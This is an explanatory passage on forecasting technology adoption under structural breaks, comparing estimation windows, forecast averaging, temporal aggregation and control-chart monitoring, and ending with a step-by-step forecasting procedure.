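A forecaster who suspects a break can try to date it and use only the later data. Pesaran and Timmermann tested this against several alternatives. The trade-off method also estimates the size of the break and calculates how much older data to keep, much as the formula above does. Cross-validation holds back the last quarter of the readings, forecasts them from every possible starting date and picks the date that gave the most accurate forecasts. Pooling, the simplest method, gives equal weight to the forecasts from all starting dates.

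They simulated 100 readings of two related variables and used them to forecast the next value of one. In the cases below, the break came 25 readings before the end. The small break raised one variable's effect on the other by half, and the large break doubled it. The table shows the mean squared error relative to that of a forecast using all the data.

| Method | No break | Small break | Large break |
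|---|---|---|---|
| Date the break, use only later data | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Trade-off method | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Cross-validation, without dating the break | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Pooling, without dating the break | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Dating the break worked best for large breaks, and pooling worked best for small ones. The trade-off method has the best theoretical justification, but it did slightly worse than dropping the older data. It relies on estimates of the break's date and size, and errors in both distort the calculation. Even when a large break occurred at reading 75, the average estimate placed it at reading 62.

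Averaging also works well in this section's example. The mean of the four growth rates from windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 years has a mean squared error of 0.0104, compared with 0.0113 for the best single window. The short windows are noisy but unbiased, while the long ones are steadier but biased, so their errors partly offset. If the rate rises by only 0.1, the error is 0.0075 with averaging and 0.0081 with the best single window. If the rate never changes, averaging has an error of 0.0065, more than twice the eight-year window's 0.0028.

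Averaging over windows gives older data less weight, because recent data appear in more of the windows. In this example the most recent year gets 47% of the weight, and each of the four oldest years gets 3%. The forecaster has to choose the shortest and longest windows, but doesn't have to know the date of the break or choose a discount rate.

*Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2011) derives the general version of these results and tests it on weekly returns of 20 stock-index futures. Forecasts averaged over windows had typical errors about 3% smaller than forecasts that used only the data after an estimated break, and were significantly more accurate for 40% to 45% of the indices, depending on the version. But they beat an ordinary expanding window by only 0.2%. Weekly returns are so hard to predict that no choice of window could have helped much. The test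 is therefore weak evidence about how much averaging would improve forecasts of a steadily growing technology.

The choice is harder when the trend has broken several times. If the growth rate has risen from each period to the next, the oldest data are the least useful. If it alternates between fast and slow, as in the pulses of wind and solar growth described earlier, old data may predict the next period better than recent data. A long-range forecaster then needs the average rate across pulses, even though a two-year window gives a better estimate of the current rate.

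### Adding readings up into longer intervals

A forecaster can add up daily or weekly data into monthly or yearly totals before fitting a model, which is called temporal aggregation. This smooths out noise and short cycles, but it leaves fewer data points and makes the latest level harder to see. For example, if use grows at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year, its average over the past year is about 14% below its current level.

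Kourentzes, Rostami-Tabar and Barrow (2017), in *Demand forecasting by temporal aggregation*, compare forecasts from the original readings, from one longer interval and from many intervals at once. For the last method, they average weekly readings over blocks of two weeks, three weeks and so on, ideally up to a year. They fit a model to each version, convert the results back to weeks, and average the estimated levels and, separately, the estimated trends. A trend that appears at only a few intervals therefore has less effect on the final forecast.

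The researchers forecast up to 13 weeks ahead for 229 series of a manufacturer's sales and 133 series of calls to a call centre. Switching to a single longer interval made almost no difference to the sales forecasts but raised the errors in the call forecasts by 8% to 12%. Using many intervals reduced errors by about 1% for sales and 2% for calls.

The difference probably comes from the kind of shocks in each data set. About 90% of the sales series fluctuated around a fixed level, while 74% of the call-centre series drifted, as series do when shocks have lasting effects. The latest reading is especially informative in a drifting series, and adding it to older readings obscures that information. In simulated drifting series, adding readings together over a single longer interval increased errors by 17% to 35%.

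*To aggregate or not to aggregate*, by Rostami-Tabar, Babai and Syntetos (2021), reaches a similar conclusion from 5,092 monthly series, nearly all with strong positive autocorrelation. Adding up the months made forecasts worse at every interval and length of record tested. In theory, aggregation can cut the mean squared error by up to 34% when high readings tend to follow low ones, and by up to 13% when readings are independent. They recommend calculating the autocorrelation at ten or more lags and keeping the original readings if it is positive at all of them.

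Most adoption series have that kind of persistence, so a forecaster should usually keep the fine data and use yearly totals only as an additional view. *Forecasting with temporal hierarchies* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to combine forecasts from all the intervals and make them consistent, so that twelve monthly forecasts add up to the yearly one. This helps if a company's warehouse plans by the month and its finance department by the year.

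### When daily and weekly data are worth having

Daily readings are most useful for estimating the present level. Suppose σ is 0.15, use grows at 0.3 a year, and each reading has a measurement error of about 5%. Averaging the last 14 days reduces the error to about 2% and cancels any weekly cycle. Averaging over 90 days brings the error back up to nearly 6%, mostly because the average lags behind growth.

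An accurate starting level matters most for short horizons. An error of 5% in the level stays at 5% throughout the forecast. On a logarithmic scale, an error of 0.1 in the yearly growth rate causes an equally large error after six months and one ten times as large after five years. Eklund and colleagues cite evidence that the accuracy of economic forecasts by the US central bank's staff depended overwhelmingly on getting the estimate for the nearest period right.

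Forecasts for the next few days or weeks need daily or weekly data because much of the variation is seasonal, as the television sales forecasts showed. Daily data can also improve a monthly series. Suppose use is 40% lower on weekend days. A 31-day month can have eight to ten weekend days, which changes its average daily use by about 3%, more than a month of growth at 0.3 a year. With daily data, the analyst can estimate the weekend effect and remove it before comparing months.

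Frequent readings help date a sudden jump, such as the effect of a price rise or a new counting method. With the noise in this example, ten days of readings on each side would show a 10% jump clearly. A change in the growth rate takes much longer to detect. If the rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the extra growth takes 2.25 years to reach two standard errors, even for an analyst who knows the old rate exactly and takes readings every hour.

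### Control charts and false alarms

Factories use control charts to detect when a process has changed. An analyst estimates the average and standard deviation from a stable period, draws limits around the average, and investigates any reading outside them. For a growing technology, the chart should show the errors of a short-term forecast, because the raw level would eventually cross any fixed limit.

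The limits on a control chart are usually set three standard deviations either side of the average. The software company SigmaXL calculates in *Average Run Length (ARL)* that a chart with these limits gives a false alarm once every 370 readings on average. The chart is slow to detect modest changes. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, it takes about 44 readings for one to fall outside the limits.

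A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small lasting shifts faster. The analyst expresses each reading as z, its distance from the usual average in standard deviations, and updates a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The chart signals an alarm when S exceeds h, and a second total tracks falls in the same way. With k = 0.5, S tends to return to zero when there is no shift. After a shift of one standard deviation, S rises by an average of 0.5 per reading and reaches h = 5 in about ten readings. SigmaXL gives an average of 10.4 readings to detect this shift and 465 readings between false alarms, so this chart detects the shift faster and gives fewer false alarms than the ordinary chart.

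Analysts can also add rules to an ordinary chart, such as treating seven readings in a row above the average as a signal. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example in which the average rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. The chart gives no signal until the fourteenth reading, when that rule applies. Such rules also cause more false alarms.

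Checking more often also increases the chance of a false alarm. The table covers the case where nothing has changed, forecast errors are independent, and the analyst applies either an ordinary 5% significance test or three-standard-deviation limits at every check.

| Check | 5% test, false alarms a year | Chance of at least one | Three-standard-deviation limits, false alarms a year | Chance of at least one |
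|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 18 | Over 99.9% | 1.0 | 63% |
| Weekly | 2.6 | 93% | 0.14 | 13% |
| Monthly | 0.6 | 46% | 0.03 | 3% |
| Yearly | 0.05 | 5% | 0.003 | 0.3% |

Someone who watches 20 products every day with the wider limits should expect about 20 false alarms a year. A Bank of England working paper, *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, warns that economists face the same problem when they repeat a test for breaks every period. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, show that an analyst who reruns a one-time test whenever new data arrive will eventually find a break that never happened. They developed tests for continuous monitoring that limit the total chance of a false alarm.

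Widening the limits reduces false alarms but slows detection. An analyst could set the limits at about 3.8 standard deviations to keep the chance of a false alarm in a year of daily checks to 5%. A shift of one standard deviation would then take more than a year to produce a reading outside them. A company watching for server overload might prefer narrower limits, because checking a false alarm takes only a few minutes.

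The test-and-switch method gained little in simulations by Eklund and colleagues, so for a long-range forecast, an alarm is a reason to look for an outage, a price change or a new definition before discarding the old data.

### A working sequence

1. Name the quantity and the horizon. "AI adoption" is too vague, because its various measures grow at different rates. "The share of firms using AI two years from now" tells the forecaster which data to collect and how to score the result.

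2. Look for changes in the definition, the sample or the test tasks. An unnoticed change that raises readings by 10% adds about 0.05 to the yearly growth rate estimated from a two-year window and 0.01 to the rate from an eight-year window. If the old and new versions ran side by side, the forecaster can use the overlap to convert one to the other. Otherwise it is safer to measure growth separately before and after the change.

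3. Choose the candidate windows before looking at their results. Lengths that double, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, cover a wide range with few choices. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest at least two or three readings for each parameter, so a logistic curve with three parameters needs at least six to nine. Choosing in advance stops the forecaster from picking the starting date that gives the most appealing answer.

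4. Backtest the windows at the intended horizon. For long horizons there are few independent tests. Ten years of data, a four-year window and a three-year horizon leave room for only two forecasts that don't overlap. Such a backtest can rule out a very bad window but can't separate two similar ones. Even Epoch AI's six-month backtest could not choose between several curves.

5. Average the forecasts from the windows that remain, and report the spread. METR's trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 implied task time horizons of 19, 37 and 93 hours after a year. Averaging the three growth rates gives about 40 hours, close to the working week that models reportedly reached, though one good result could be luck. A reader also needs to see the range from 19 to 93, which is still too narrow as a full error margin because it leaves out future shocks and the error in the starting level.

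6. Take the ceiling from outside the data. Suppose 10% of firms use a product and the share is growing at a rate of 0.5 a year. On a logistic curve, next year's forecast is about 16% whether the ceiling is 40% or 100%. In five years, the forecast is 36% with the lower ceiling and 64% with the higher one. Interviews about which firms have any use for the product would do more to narrow that range than another year of daily counts.
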